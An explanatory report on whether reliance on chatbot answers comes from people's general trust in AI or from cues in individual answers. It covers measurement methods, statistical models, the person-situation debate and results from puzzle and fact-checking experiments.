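# Does reliance on AI follow from general trust in AI or from features of the individual answer?

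## What are reliance, general trust in AI and answer-level cues?

Reliance on AI means acting on an AI system's answer, such as by submitting it, repeating it or taking the medicine it recommends. Chatbots are often right but sometimes wrong, and their wrong answers tend to read much like their right ones, so researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction study when people accept an answer. They examine two possible influences, general trust in AI and cues in the individual answer. General trust is a person's fairly stable attitude to AI systems as a class, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. A cue is a feature of a single answer that a reader can notice, such as a hedge, a citation or the answer's length.

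Suppose Ana and Ben are both trying to work out the price of a pen. A notebook and the pen cost $1.10 together, and the notebook costs $1 more than the pen. Both ask a chatbot and read the same confident reply that the pen costs 10 cents, because $1.10 minus $1 leaves 10 cents. The reply is wrong, because a 10-cent pen would mean a $1.10 notebook and a total of $1.20. The correct price is 5 cents. Ana submits 10 cents, but Ben submits 5 cents.

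Shaw and Nave set up nearly this situation in experiments from January 2026. Participants solved seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and some could consult ChatGPT inside the survey. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give either the right answer or the tempting one, with a short rationale in both cases. Participants were free to follow or override it.

Perhaps Ana followed the chatbot and Ben did not because of what they already thought of AI. Ana considers AI systems reliable and would have accepted almost any answer, while Ben doubts them all. Another explanation is that Ana responded to cues in the reply, which sounded sure, included a reason and showed no sign of doubt. If so, she would have done the sum herself had the chatbot hedged. Ben read the same words, so this explanation also requires that he weighed them differently, perhaps by looking at the subtraction and ignoring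 the tone. Cues more easily explain why Ana accepts this answer and rejects the chatbot's next one, which her general attitude to AI cannot explain alone. Ben may also simply have known the puzzle.

The best way to improve reliance depends on what drives it. If general trust does, people's attitudes need to change, through training, warnings or a standing notice that chatbots make mistakes. But general wariness applies to right answers too, so it could lead Ana to reject good advice as well as bad. If cues drive reliance, developers can change the answers, for instance by using confident wording only when the system is likely to be right. That could help readers tell good answers from bad ones, though a developer could also use such cues to make every answer sound right. Finding out what drives reliance takes statistical tests, because single cases like Ana's can't show it.

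### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

The usual definitions come from research on autopilots and industrial controls. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, and they link it to trust with a model from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude, the attitude leads to an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances permit.

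Circumstances often keep people from relying on a machine they trust. An operator may have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it is more trouble than it is worth. Conversely, Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022) point out in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, a framework for judging when autonomous space technology is ready for use, that an overloaded operator is likely to rely on an automated assistant even without trusting it. As Lee and See put it, trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". Ana's 10 cents is therefore weak evidence about her opinion of AI, since she may just have been in a hurry.

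The organisational researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) instead defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention than an attitude. *Trust Us*, a paper on the two definitions, connects them by saying that a person forms the intention by weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. So Ana and Ben could hold the same attitude but form different intentions if a wrong answer would harm Ben more. Other researchers call the behaviour itself "demonstrated trust", a usage that Raees and Papangelis (2026) describe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, their review of how studies measure reliance. Under that usage, we can't ask whether trust leads to reliance, because the two are the same thing.

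Consulting an AI system is different from adopting its answer. Shaw and Nave record whether each participant used the chat and, if so, whether they adopted its recommendation. A person who praises AI in a survey may never use a chatbot, and a frequent user may still reject half of its answers.

### Dispositional, situational and learned trust

Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a later paper also titled *Trust in automation*, reviewed 127 studies and sorted the variation in people's trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, and researchers have looked for its causes in culture, age, gender and personality. Situational trust depends on the setting and the person's current state, including workload. Learned trust comes from experience with a particular system. It can start with the system's reputation, before the person has used it, and then changes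 as they see it succeed or fail. Ben's dispositional trust might be low because he is suspicious of machines in general, his situational trust might depend on having a free afternoon for the puzzle, and his learned trust might be lower because this chatbot got a sum wrong last week.

General trust in AI is closest to the dispositional layer, but it doesn't fit there exactly. It is partly learned, because people base their opinion of AI partly on the chatbots they have used, though it isn't tied to one system. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) separate the layers partly by timing. They treat propensity to trust as stable and recommend measuring it before the person meets the system, while the attitude to the system itself forms during the interaction. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that it is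 still uncertain how far a disposition turns into behaviour.

According to Lee and See, trust in a system can reflect only its long-run record, or it can rise and fall with the system's performance from moment to moment. Trust that changed with every answer would be very hard to distinguish from a response to that answer's cues. The contrast between general trust and cues therefore only makes sense if general trust changes slowly and is measured separately.

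Some questionnaires measure general trust with statements about AI as a class. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a survey of public perceptions of AI, asked people to rate "I believe that AI will produce output that is accurate" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The scale in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) also has items that express distrust, such as "AI sometimes deceives people". The widely used Trust in Automation Scale instead has items about a single system. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) reprint all twelve in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, including "I am confident in the system" and, scored in reverse, "The system is deceptive".

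You can't reliably tell from a scale's name which of these it measures. Beltrão and colleagues describe their scale as measuring propensity to trust technology, but respondents filled it in after watching a video about one application, either police facial recognition or biometric payment. Shaw and Nave's participants completed a three-item "Trust in AI" scale, credited to the developers of the Trust in Automation Scale, after the puzzles. Many had spent the session with one assistant, so their ratings may reflect trust in that assistant as much as in AI in general.

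Some questionnaires also ask about intentions. *From tools to thieves* has separate items on how willing people would be to rely on information from AI. These items measure what people say they would do, which is different from reliance itself.

### Cues in a single answer

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe how language models can mimic experts through citations, structured responses and assertive phrasing. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, define several such features tightly enough for software to detect them in hundreds of thousands of chatbot replies. The main cues are these:

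- Confidence wording runs from strong assertion ("the pen certainly costs 10 cents") to hedges and disclaimers ("probably 10 cents, but check the sum").
- Fluency is how smoothly and grammatically the text reads, a surface quality that *LLM or Human?* (2026) keeps apart from depth and originality.
- Length is the amount of text, whatever is in it.
- Detail is the number of specific facts, figures or steps, which a short answer can have and a long one can lack.
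- Reasons are the explanation that comes with the answer, sometimes including a "reasoning trace", text that looks like the model's working but does not reveal its internal computation.
- Sources range from a vague appeal to "research" to a link the reader can open.
- Tone covers warmth, friendliness and flattery; *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), for example, treats warm wording as a cue in its own right.

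In real answers, these cues occur together. A longer answer usually has more detail and more reasons, so an experimenter studying length alone has to hold the other cues constant.

Biswas and Lin distinguish two forms of the sources cue, naming a source and linking to one. "According to the agency's official notice, applications close Friday" suggests that evidence exists. A link to the notice lets the reader check, though the linked page may not support the claim.

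Cues also differ in validity, meaning how well they distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The word "certainly" is a useful cue if a chatbot writes it in 90 of every 100 right answers and 20 of every 100 wrong ones, but it is useless if the chatbot writes it in 90 of every 100 of both. The failed subtraction in the reply to Ana and Ben was a much better cue than the confident tone, but noticing it took some arithmetic.

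### How experiments measure reliance

In the standard experiment, a participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then keeps or revises their own. Researchers call this a judge-advisor system, with the participant as judge. The method predates chatbots, and *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) used it to study advice between people. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, choose between two predictions about that person and rate their confidence. They then read the AI's prediction with an explanation, pick out the features it highlighted to show they have read it, and predict again. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed advice with conversation. Participants answer 30 two-option questions, discuss five of them with an advisor for up to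 five minutes each, and answer those five again.

Researchers ask participants for a first answer, before showing them the advice, to separate influence from agreement. Shaw and Nave don't ask for one, so a participant who consults a faulty assistant and enters 10 cents may already have had that answer in mind. They instead use a comparison group with no AI to see how people do unaided. But requiring a first answer makes people think before they see the advice, which someone typing a question into a chatbot at home may not do.

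For numerical answers the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

*Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) gives an example in which a person first estimates 150, receives the advice 163 and settles on 155. The weight is (155 − 150) / (163 − 150) = 5/13, or about 0.38, so the person has moved about 38% of the way to the advice. A weight of 0 means no movement, and a weight of 1 means full adoption.

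The ratio is unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the advice had been 151, the same move from 150 to 155 would give a weight of 5, and advice of exactly 150 would mean dividing by zero. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), which reports a forecasting experiment, therefore excludes rounds where the gap is under five units and clips the remaining ratios to the range from 0 to 1. Different responses to advice can also produce the same average weight. A mean of 0.4 can come from ten people who each move 40% of the way to the advice, or from four who adopt it outright and six who ignore it. For this reason, Himmelstein and Budescu's model treats declining, adopting and compromising as separate responses.

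With yes/no questions, or any choice between fixed options, a person can't move part of the way toward the AI's answer, so the measure of reliance is the following rate, the share of AI answers that the person adopts. Say the AI answers ten questions and gets six right. Ana adopts five of the right answers and three of the wrong ones, while Ben adopts all six right answers and two wrong ones. Both have an overall following rate of 80%, which doesn't show that Ben follows more of the right answers than Ana (100% against 83%) and fewer of the wrong ones (50% against 75%).

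### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance is following a wrong AI answer, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one that is better than one's own. Research on automation has long used the similar terms misuse and disuse, and Lee and See give a real example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of the benefit the controllers offered.

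Over-reliance and under-reliance, like reliance itself, describe what a person does. A person who distrusts chatbots still over-relies by submitting a chatbot's wrong answer, and a person who admires them still under-relies by replacing a chatbot's right answer with a wrong one.

Studies define over-reliance differently. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only people who start with the right answer, see wrong advice and switch to it. Under that definition, Ana over-relied only if she had 5 cents in mind before the chatbot replied. A broader definition, which covers any acceptance of incorrect advice, also counts her if she first thought of 10 cents and the chatbot confirmed it. The narrower definition isolates the harm that the advice did, but it misses people who would have caught their own mistake if the chatbot had not agreed with them.

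## What evidence would show which of the two matters more?

The claim that general trust "drives" reliance, or that cues do, can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

The question can be about why some people follow AI more often than others. Suppose Ana accepts 16 of 20 chatbot answers and Ben accepts 10 of the same 20. To explain the gap, a researcher would check whether people who score higher on trust in AI also follow it more often. Because Ana and Ben saw the same answers, features of those answers can explain the gap only if the two react to them differently.

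The claim that one matters more can also be about which answers a person follows. Say Ben accepted nine of ten plainly worded answers but only one of ten hedged ones. His general trust in AI can't explain that difference, so the researcher compares how Ben responded to different answers.

Or it can be a causal claim, that changing trust or the cue would change what people do. Comparing people is a poor way to test this. Ana may follow the chatbot more than Ben does because she knows less maths, and people who know less maths may also think better of chatbots. Her trust score would then predict how often she follows it, but a course that made her more sceptical of AI might not change that. Conversely, if everyone in a sample trusted AI equally, trust would explain none of the differences between them, yet a scandal that lowered everyone's trust could still cut reliance sharply.

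The same data can give different answers to these questions. If everyone in a group accepts the same 14 confident answers and rejects the same 6 hedged ones, nobody follows AI more than anybody else, and the wording predicts every decision. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of how people judge financial advice, includes a check that separates differences between people from differences between pieces of advice. Each participant judged four pieces of advice, so the analysis can split each rating into the participant's average and the rating's distance from that average. However, the study measured intended reliance rather than behaviour.

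### A model with both influences

Statisticians have a standard model for repeated yes/no decisions, the mixed logistic regression, which has room for trust and cues together. For one person deciding about one answer, it is:

log-odds of following = baseline + effect of trust + effect of cue + trust-by-cue interaction + person term + question term

The odds of following are the chance of following divided by the chance of not following, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A 70% chance means odds of 70/30, or 2.33, and log-odds of 0.85. A 50% chance means log-odds of 0. Effects can be added on this scale because every total corresponds to a chance between 0% and 100%.

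The parts on the right are these:

- The baseline is the log-odds for a typical person with average trust who reads a plainly worded answer to a typical question.
- The effect of trust is how far the log-odds rise with each standard deviation on the trust questionnaire.
- The effect of the cue is how far they move when the answer has the cue, such as a hedge.
- The interaction is how far a person's trust changes the effect of the cue. People who trust AI might, for instance, take less notice of hedges.
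- The person term is whatever else makes this person follow more or less than others across all the questions, such as haste or ignorance of the subject.
- The question term is whatever makes people in general more or less ready to accept the answer to this question, such as its difficulty.

*Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) shows with hypothetical and real data that leaving out the person term or the question term can badly distort the results. A study in which 200 people each answer 20 questions yields 4,000 decisions, but only 200 trust scores and 20 questions. If the analyst ignores the differences between questions, the findings apply to new people only if they answer exactly the same questions, as Wolsiefer points out for tests of implicit attitudes. Some experiments on AI advice, such as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), include both terms.

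Even with all six parts known, the model gives only a probability that Ana will follow an answer. We can picture her as having a numerical leaning for or against each answer, and following it when that number is above zero. The six parts make up the predictable portion of her leaning. A random remainder covers everything else, such as a lapse of attention or something she happens to know about this one question. The variance of this remainder is set at 3.29 by definition rather than estimated, as the University of Bristol's *Multilevel Models for Binary Responses* explains, and this sets the unit for all the other numbers.

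Whether such a leaning exists is debatable. The University of Bristol's *Partitioning variation across levels* describes the idea as reasonable when a yes-or-no outcome comes from dividing a continuous quantity, as a pass mark divides exam scores, and harder to justify for outcomes such as death or voting. Following an answer is a choice, like voting, but people can usually say how convinced they were, so the idea of a leaning has some basis.

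### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose researchers first fit the model without trust or cues and find a variance of 1.0 between people and 0.8 between questions. Adding the 3.29 for the remainder gives a total of 5.09, so people account for about 20% of the variance in leaning, questions for about 16% and the remainder for about 65%.

Trust can explain only part of the 20% of variance that lies between people, since people also differ in knowledge, patience and much else. If the trust score correlates 0.4 with the person term, trust explains 16% of the variance between people (0.4 squared), or about 3% of the total.

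That 3% looks very low for general trust, but most of the other 97% is unexplained and can't be attributed to cues. Even the 16% for questions doesn't measure the effect of cues, because questions differ in how hard they are and how tempting their wrong answers are.

The 3% also describes single decisions. If everyone answers the same questions, so that differences between questions drop out, the trust score's correlation with the leaning in one decision is

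0.4 / √(1.0 + 3.29) ≈ 0.19

and its correlation with the average of twenty decisions is

0.4 / √(1.0 + 3.29/20) ≈ 0.37

Averaging twenty decisions divides the variance of the random remainder by twenty and leaves the person's stable tendency intact. With more and more decisions the correlation approaches 0.4, but it can't go higher. (Correlations with recorded choices would be somewhat lower, because a bare yes or no discards how close the person came to choosing the other way.)

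Now add the cue. One standard deviation of trust is worth 0.4 log-odds in this example, and hedging takes away 0.8. With no interaction, a person who is otherwise typical follows these shares of answers:

| General trust in AI | Plain answer | Hedged answer |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 61% | 41% |
| Average | 70% | 51% |
| One standard deviation above average | 78% | 61% |

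Hedging cuts following from 70% to 51%, while an extra standard deviation of trust raises it from 70% to 78%. In log-odds, the effect of hedging is twice as large, but this compares the whole difference between a hedged and a plain answer with one arbitrary step on a questionnaire. A fairly distrustful person and a fairly trusting one are two steps apart, which changes the log-odds by 0.8, as much as hedging does. This is why the table shows 61% both for a distrustful person given a plain answer and for a trusting person given a hedged one.

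Shares of variance don't show which matters more either, because they depend on how common the cue is. If half the answers contain hedges, hedging contributes a variance of 0.8² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.16, the same as trust. If only one answer in ten contains a hedge, hedging contributes about 0.06, although its effect on each hedged answer is just as large. The question of which matters more can therefore be answered only for a specified range of people and mix of answers.

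An interaction between trust and hedging would change the table. If each extra standard deviation of trust weakened the effect of hedging by 0.2 log-odds, hedging would lower following by about 12 points among the trusting people (78% to 66%) and by about 24 among the distrustful ones (61% to 37%). Hedging would then have no single effect to compare with that of trust. Effects measured in percentage points can also differ between groups when the model has no interaction. A drop of 0.8 log-odds takes 19 points off a baseline of 70% but only about 5 off a baseline of 95%, because the same change in log-odds moves a percentage less when it is close to 100%.

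The percentages in the table are for a typical person and differ from the average across many people. *Module 7*, Steele's course text on these models, explains that an effect of this kind compares cases within the same group, which here means the same person. *The coefficient of determination R2 and intra-class correlation coefficient* (Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth, 2017) points out that converting the middle of the log-odds scale into a percentage doesn't give the average percentage. By a common approximation, average following in the example would fall from about 66% to 51% with hedging, a drop of 15 points instead of 19. The same paper describes another way to calculate the remainder, which makes it at least 4 for a single yes/no choice. That would lower the share for people from 20% to 17% or less without any change in behaviour.

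### The person-situation debate

Personality psychologists spent over two decades on an older form of this dispute. It followed Walter Mischel's 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*, in which he argued that people behave too inconsistently for broad traits to predict much. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) describes a 1929 study by Theodore Newcomb of 51 boys at a summer camp. Newcomb kept daily records of their behavior, including how much each boy talked at meals, and expected the outgoing boys to be outgoing everywhere. Across 21 situations, the average correlation in their behavior was about 0.14.

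Critics of traits claimed that correlations between personality and behaviour seldom exceed 0.30, or 0.40 at most, and concluded that situations matter more. In *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter published by W. W. Norton, the psychologist David Funder objects that this conclusion also requires evidence of how strongly situations affect behaviour. Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the results of some classic experiments to correlations. In Stanley Milgram's studies, in which an experimenter told people to give someone electric shocks, isolating the victim correlated 0.42 with obedience. In other experiments, the number of bystanders correlated −0.38 with helping in an emergency. These situational effects were about as large as the trait effects that critics had considered small, and a later review put the typical effect of a situation at 0.21.

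In the invented example, if half the answers contain hedges, hedging and trust each correlate about 0.19 with reliance in a single decision. A researcher who reported a correlation of "only 0.19" for trust but a fall in reliance "from 70% to 51%" for hedging would make two equal influences look very different.

Seymour Epstein replied to Mischel in 1979 that psychologists had been wrong to try to predict single acts. One act depends on mood, circumstances and luck, which largely cancel out over many acts, so a trait should predict a person's average much better. Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, tested this idea on 42 students whose watches sounded an alarm at two random times a day for six weeks. Each time, the students recorded their feelings and what they were doing. Single responses were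 rarely very consistent from one situation to another, but people's averages were. Over three weeks, the stability correlations were 0.79 for positive feelings and 0.81 for negative ones.

The rise from 0.19 to 0.37 in the worked example illustrates Epstein's argument. Trust predicts Ana's overall record better than it predicts a single decision, even though its influence on each decision stays the same. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* concludes that the critics of traits were right about momentary behaviour and the defenders were right about long-run trends. For AI, this would mean that general trust is a poor predictor of whether Ana accepts the chatbot's next answer, but a better predictor of how many answers she accepts in a year.

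Mischel accepted that averages reveal stable differences between people, but thought they also hide how each person's behaviour varies with the situation. Two people can be equally aggressive on average, one towards those with less power and the other towards those with more. If each keeps to their pattern, it is part of their personality. Mischel called the arguments over whether person or situation explained more variance "heated but futile".

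The same could be true of readers. Suppose Ana follows answers with citations and ignores confident wording, while Ben does the opposite. They might have identical trust scores and following rates, and the average effect of each cue could be close to zero if their reactions cancel out. Researchers can check for this with a model that lets a cue's effect vary from person to person, provided each person sees enough answers with and without the cue. Mischel's objection is a good reason to do so, but the original comparison is still useful because a developer who must choose one wording for everybody needs to know its average effect.

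### Attitude and behaviour at the same level of generality

A weak correlation can also come from asking about the wrong attitude. Armitage and Christian describe a 1937 study by Corey, who used an established and reliable attitude scale and still found a correlation of only 0.02 between attitude and behaviour. They explain that a common mistake was to use a broad attitude, such as a person's view of religion, to predict a specific behaviour, such as going to church.

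Ajzen and Fishbein (1977) argued in *Attitude-Behavior Relations* that an attitude should match the behaviour it is used to predict in target, action, context and time. In their review, attitudes and behaviour were strongly related only when at least the target and the action corresponded closely. For example, to predict whether someone will exercise in the gym next week, a researcher would ask about their attitude to exercising in the gym next week, not their attitude to health.

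Most questionnaires on general trust in AI fail this test when researchers use them to predict one decision. For example, the statement "I believe that AI will produce output that is accurate" is about AI in general and mentions no action, while the behaviour to predict is Ana submitting one chatbot's answer to one puzzle. A matching question would be "How willing are you to submit this chatbot's answer to the pen puzzle without checking it?"

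Ana's reply to that question would probably predict her behaviour well, but it would reveal little about her general trust in AI. She would be stating an intention, and she may base it on the same cues that the researcher wants to compare with trust. Matching the question to the behaviour in this way raises the correlation by measuring something other than general trust.

The other route is to measure a wider range of behaviour, because a fair test of general trust would record what people do with several AI systems, on different topics and over weeks. Giving people twenty puzzles with one chatbot reduces the noise, but it still measures only how they use that chatbot. Even if general trust predicts little in a single-chatbot experiment, it may predict a good deal across the many systems that people use.

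### Design traps

Several common features of experiments can bias the comparison towards trust or towards cues, including asking about trust after the task. Someone who has just accepted 16 answers out of 20 may report high trust because the answers seemed good, or to appear consistent. The trust score then partly reflects the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Shaw and Nave's trust scale could have this problem.

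Trust ratings given after people read an answer can mislead, because features of the answer may have shaped them. If confident wording raises trust in the answer, and that trust leads people to follow it, including both in a statistical model shifts some of the wording's estimated effect to trust. The wording can then appear to have no effect even when it raised that trust.

What the trust scale measures matters as well as its timing. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), trust scores correlated 0.425 with following the AI's recommendations, which is high for a correlation between an attitude and behavior. But the researchers interpret their scale as essentially a measure of "subjective reliance" on the AI's output. If they are right, the correlation is mostly between reported and actual reliance, so it can't show that a general attitude to AI affects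 reliance.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) measures trust in generative AI with a survey before the tasks, which avoids the problem of timing. A smaller drawback is that questions about trust may put people on their guard. Asking them a week earlier would help.

Experimenters can also make cues unnaturally strong. A chatbot might ordinarily write "probably" once, whereas an experimenter who wants a clear result might put a warning in every sentence. If that doubled the effect of hedging in the worked example to 1.6 log-odds, the chance that a user follows an answer would fall from 70% to 32%. With warnings in half the answers, the cue's share of the variance would rise from 3% to 11%. Trust would look unimportant by comparison, but only because the experiment exaggerated the cue and not the differences in trust. Strong cues can show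 whether a cue has any effect, but to compare its influence with that of trust, researchers need wording that real chatbots produce, about as often as they produce it.

Trust also looks less important than it is when it varies little in the sample. People who volunteer for a study of chatbots may mostly like them already. If the standard deviation of trust is half as large in the sample as in the population, and each point on the trust scale has the same effect on behaviour, the correlation between trust and the person term drops from 0.4 to about 0.21. Trust's share of the total variance falls from 3% to under 1%. Recruiting only enthusiasts and sceptics would make trust look more important than it is.

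The hardest mistake to avoid is treating both effects as causal when a study randomises the cues but only observes the attitudes. The University of Bristol text gives the example of cancer patients who receive different doses of chemotherapy. If doctors assign the doses at random, the effect of dose on side effects can be interpreted as causal, but the coefficient for gender in the same model only compares men with women. An experimenter can randomly decide whether Ana reads a hedge, but her attitude to AI is already formed and is tied to other things about her, including what she knows about maths.

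In the study of cognitive forcing functions, which are design features meant to make users think before they accept AI output, the researchers assigned the features to participants but only measured their trust and need for cognition (the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking). This is a sensible way to study the features, but it can't establish what effect changing participants' trust would have.

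To find that out, researchers would have to randomise something that shifts general trust. For instance, they could give one group accurate reports of AI failures and another group reports of AI successes, then have everyone use a system that the reports don't mention. They would also need to check that the reports changed attitudes to AI in general and didn't just make people more careful with every source. The result would still depend on how much the reports changed people's trust. In the worked example, a campaign would have to lower average trust by two standard deviations to reduce following as much as a hedge does, and it would also reduce following of the plain answers.

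## Do people who trust AI more follow its answers more?

In recent experiments, people who report more trust in AI follow its answers more, including the wrong ones. It is less clear whether general trust in AI causes this, because researchers have usually asked about trust only after people had used the system.

The best evidence comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), the study with puzzles like Ana and Ben's. In its three experiments, 1,372 people made 9,593 attempts at puzzles.

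### Puzzles with an unreliable assistant

The laboratory experiment had 359 participants. About a third had no AI, and the other 238 could open a chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Shaw and Nave set to give right or wrong answers at random. These participants opened the chat for just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones.

People without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to the AI chat solved 71.0% of the puzzles where the chat was set to be right and 31.5% of those where it was set to be wrong. Both chat figures include puzzles where people never opened it.

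In the time-limit experiment, 485 people had access to the same kind of assistant, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Those without a limit followed 80.3% of the right answers they saw and 74.6% of the wrong ones. Those with a limit followed 67.4% of the right answers and 72.3% of the wrong ones, but Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the time limit made people less selective about which answers they followed.

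In the payment experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct solution and found out immediately whether they had solved each puzzle. They followed 57.7% of the wrong answers, against 80.0% in the group without payment or feedback, and slightly more of the right ones (92.2% against 87.6%). People were assigned to the groups at random, so differences in their initial attitudes to AI are unlikely to explain the 22-point gap in following wrong answers. Over-reliance therefore depends a good deal on circumstances, even if trust also contributes.

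Right and wrong answers both came with a short rationale, so tone and length probably did little to help people tell them apart. The experiments can therefore show how trust relates to reliance when these cues are similar, but not whether trust or the cues matter more.

### What trust in AI predicts

Besides the trust scale, participants filled in a short questionnaire on need for cognition and took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The table shows how each trait relates to what people did. Each number is an odds ratio for a one-standard-deviation increase in the trait, so 2 means the odds double and 0.5 means they halve. An asterisk marks a result that chance could easily explain.

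| Outcome | Trust in AI | Need for cognition | Fluid intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the chat (laboratory) | 1.64 | 0.65 | 0.70* |
| Following a wrong answer after opening it (laboratory) | 3.47 | 0.74* | 0.23 |
| Following any answer after opening it (time limit) | 2.51 | 0.84* | 1.09* |
| Accuracy gap between right and wrong assistance (all experiments) | 2.81 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Adopting a wrong answer instead of correcting it (all experiments) | 4.36 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

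Overall, the odds of solving a puzzle were about 16 times higher when the assistant was right than when it was wrong, and each standard deviation of trust multiplied that ratio by 2.81. This pooled figure describes how much a person's success depended on the assistant being right, not the effect of trust on following its answers. A person could have a large gap because they opened the chat often or because they believed what they read there, so the figure seems to mix consulting the assistant with adopting its answers.

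The last row comes closer to measuring adoption alone. When people opened the chat and the AI's answer was wrong, they adopted it 73.2% of the time, rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time. Shaw and Nave leave out the last group in this comparison, which puts the adoption rate at about 79%. If that is the rate for a person of average trust, an odds ratio of 4.36 implies about 94% for someone one standard deviation more trusting and 46% for someone one standard deviation less trusting. These percentages are rough, but the difference is large.

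Trust may also predict whether people follow right answers. The laboratory results are little help here because people followed nearly all the right answers, which left trust little room to make a difference. The time-limit experiment is more useful because its odds ratio of 2.51 covers right and wrong answers together. Applied to the rates in the group without a time limit, this ratio implies that people one standard deviation above average in trust would follow about 91% of right answers and 88% of wrong ones, while people one standard deviation below average would follow about 62% and 54%. These estimates assume that trust has the same effect on both kinds of answer, and a single odds ratio isn't enough to test that.

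Fluid intelligence has a different pattern from trust. In the laboratory, people who scored high on it were much less likely to follow wrong answers. In the time-limit experiment, which analyzed right and wrong answers together, it had no clear relation to following. This could happen if people with high fluid intelligence follow more right answers and fewer wrong ones, because the two tendencies would cancel out. Fluid intelligence would then go with better discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Trust looks more like a lower acceptance threshold, meaning that people who trust AI more will follow less convincing answers. This reading is plausible but not demonstrated, because the two experiments differed in other ways, including who took part.

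If this finding is correct, whether trust helps people depends on how often the AI is right. In these experiments, the assistant was wrong about half the time. At the rates just given, for every 100 answers, the trusting person would adopt about 15 more right answers than the distrustful one, but also about 17 more wrong ones. If the assistant were right 90% of the time, the trusting person would adopt about 26 more right answers and 3 more wrong ones.

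### Need for cognition

Shaw and Nave expected people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition, to resist the assistant more, and their results partly supported this. In the laboratory, people with a higher need for cognition opened the chat less often and solved more of the puzzles on which the assistant was set to be wrong. But among people who opened the chat, need for cognition didn't reliably predict whether they followed a wrong answer. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out much (95% interval for the odds ratio 0.36 to 1.51). In the time-limit experiment, there was also no clear link between need for cognition and following the assistant's answers.

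In the pooled data, people one standard deviation higher in need for cognition had roughly half the odds of adopting a wrong answer rather than correcting it. However, a correction counts here only if the person went on to solve the puzzle, so the comparison partly measures puzzle skill, not just willingness to reject the assistant. The same caveat applies to fluid intelligence. On present evidence, need for cognition affects whether people ask the AI at all, and probably also what they do with a wrong answer, but it is a weaker predictor than trust.

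### Did trust come first?

Participants rated their trust in AI after the puzzles, so those who caught the assistant in an error may have given lower ratings as a result. In the laboratory experiment, the correlations among the traits were all small, between −0.19 and 0.18, which is some evidence that trust scores don't simply reflect ability. If trust scores were low mainly because clever participants had spotted the errors, we might expect a stronger negative correlation between trust and fluid intelligence. But people can spot errors for other reasons, such as having seen the puzzle before, so the correlations don't show whether low trust came before or after spotting the errors.

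Trust also predicted who used the assistant. In the time-limit experiment, the 315 people who opened the chat at least twice had an average trust score of 4.44, while the 170 who opened it once or never averaged 3.45. Shaw and Nave's test of this difference has more than 2,000 degrees of freedom, although only 485 people took part. It appears to count each person several times, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. The conclusion probably holds, because more trusting people also used the chat more in a separate analysis without this problem. But here too, people may have come to trust the assistant because they had used it.

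### A fact-checking study with conflicting correlations

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people eight claims to assess, such as that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. For each claim, participants saw an AI system's verdict, true or false, and its certainty as a percentage. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two pieces of evidence before choosing to use the AI's verdict or "do more research". They used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. They were much more selective than the people with the puzzles, perhaps because they had evidence to check and could postpone a decision without penalty.

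Afterwards, they rated ten statements about the system. Their total trust scores correlated 0.425 with how often they had used its predictions, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variance in use (0.425 squared). Use was totaled for each person over eight claims, so this percentage doesn't apply to single decisions, and it combines correct and wrong predictions.

Warren and colleagues report a negative correlation between trust and use of the AI's predictions in every experimental group, so more trusting people tended to use the predictions less. The correlation was −0.35 among people who saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, −0.17 among those who saw reasons for its verdict, and −0.35 among those who saw no explanation.

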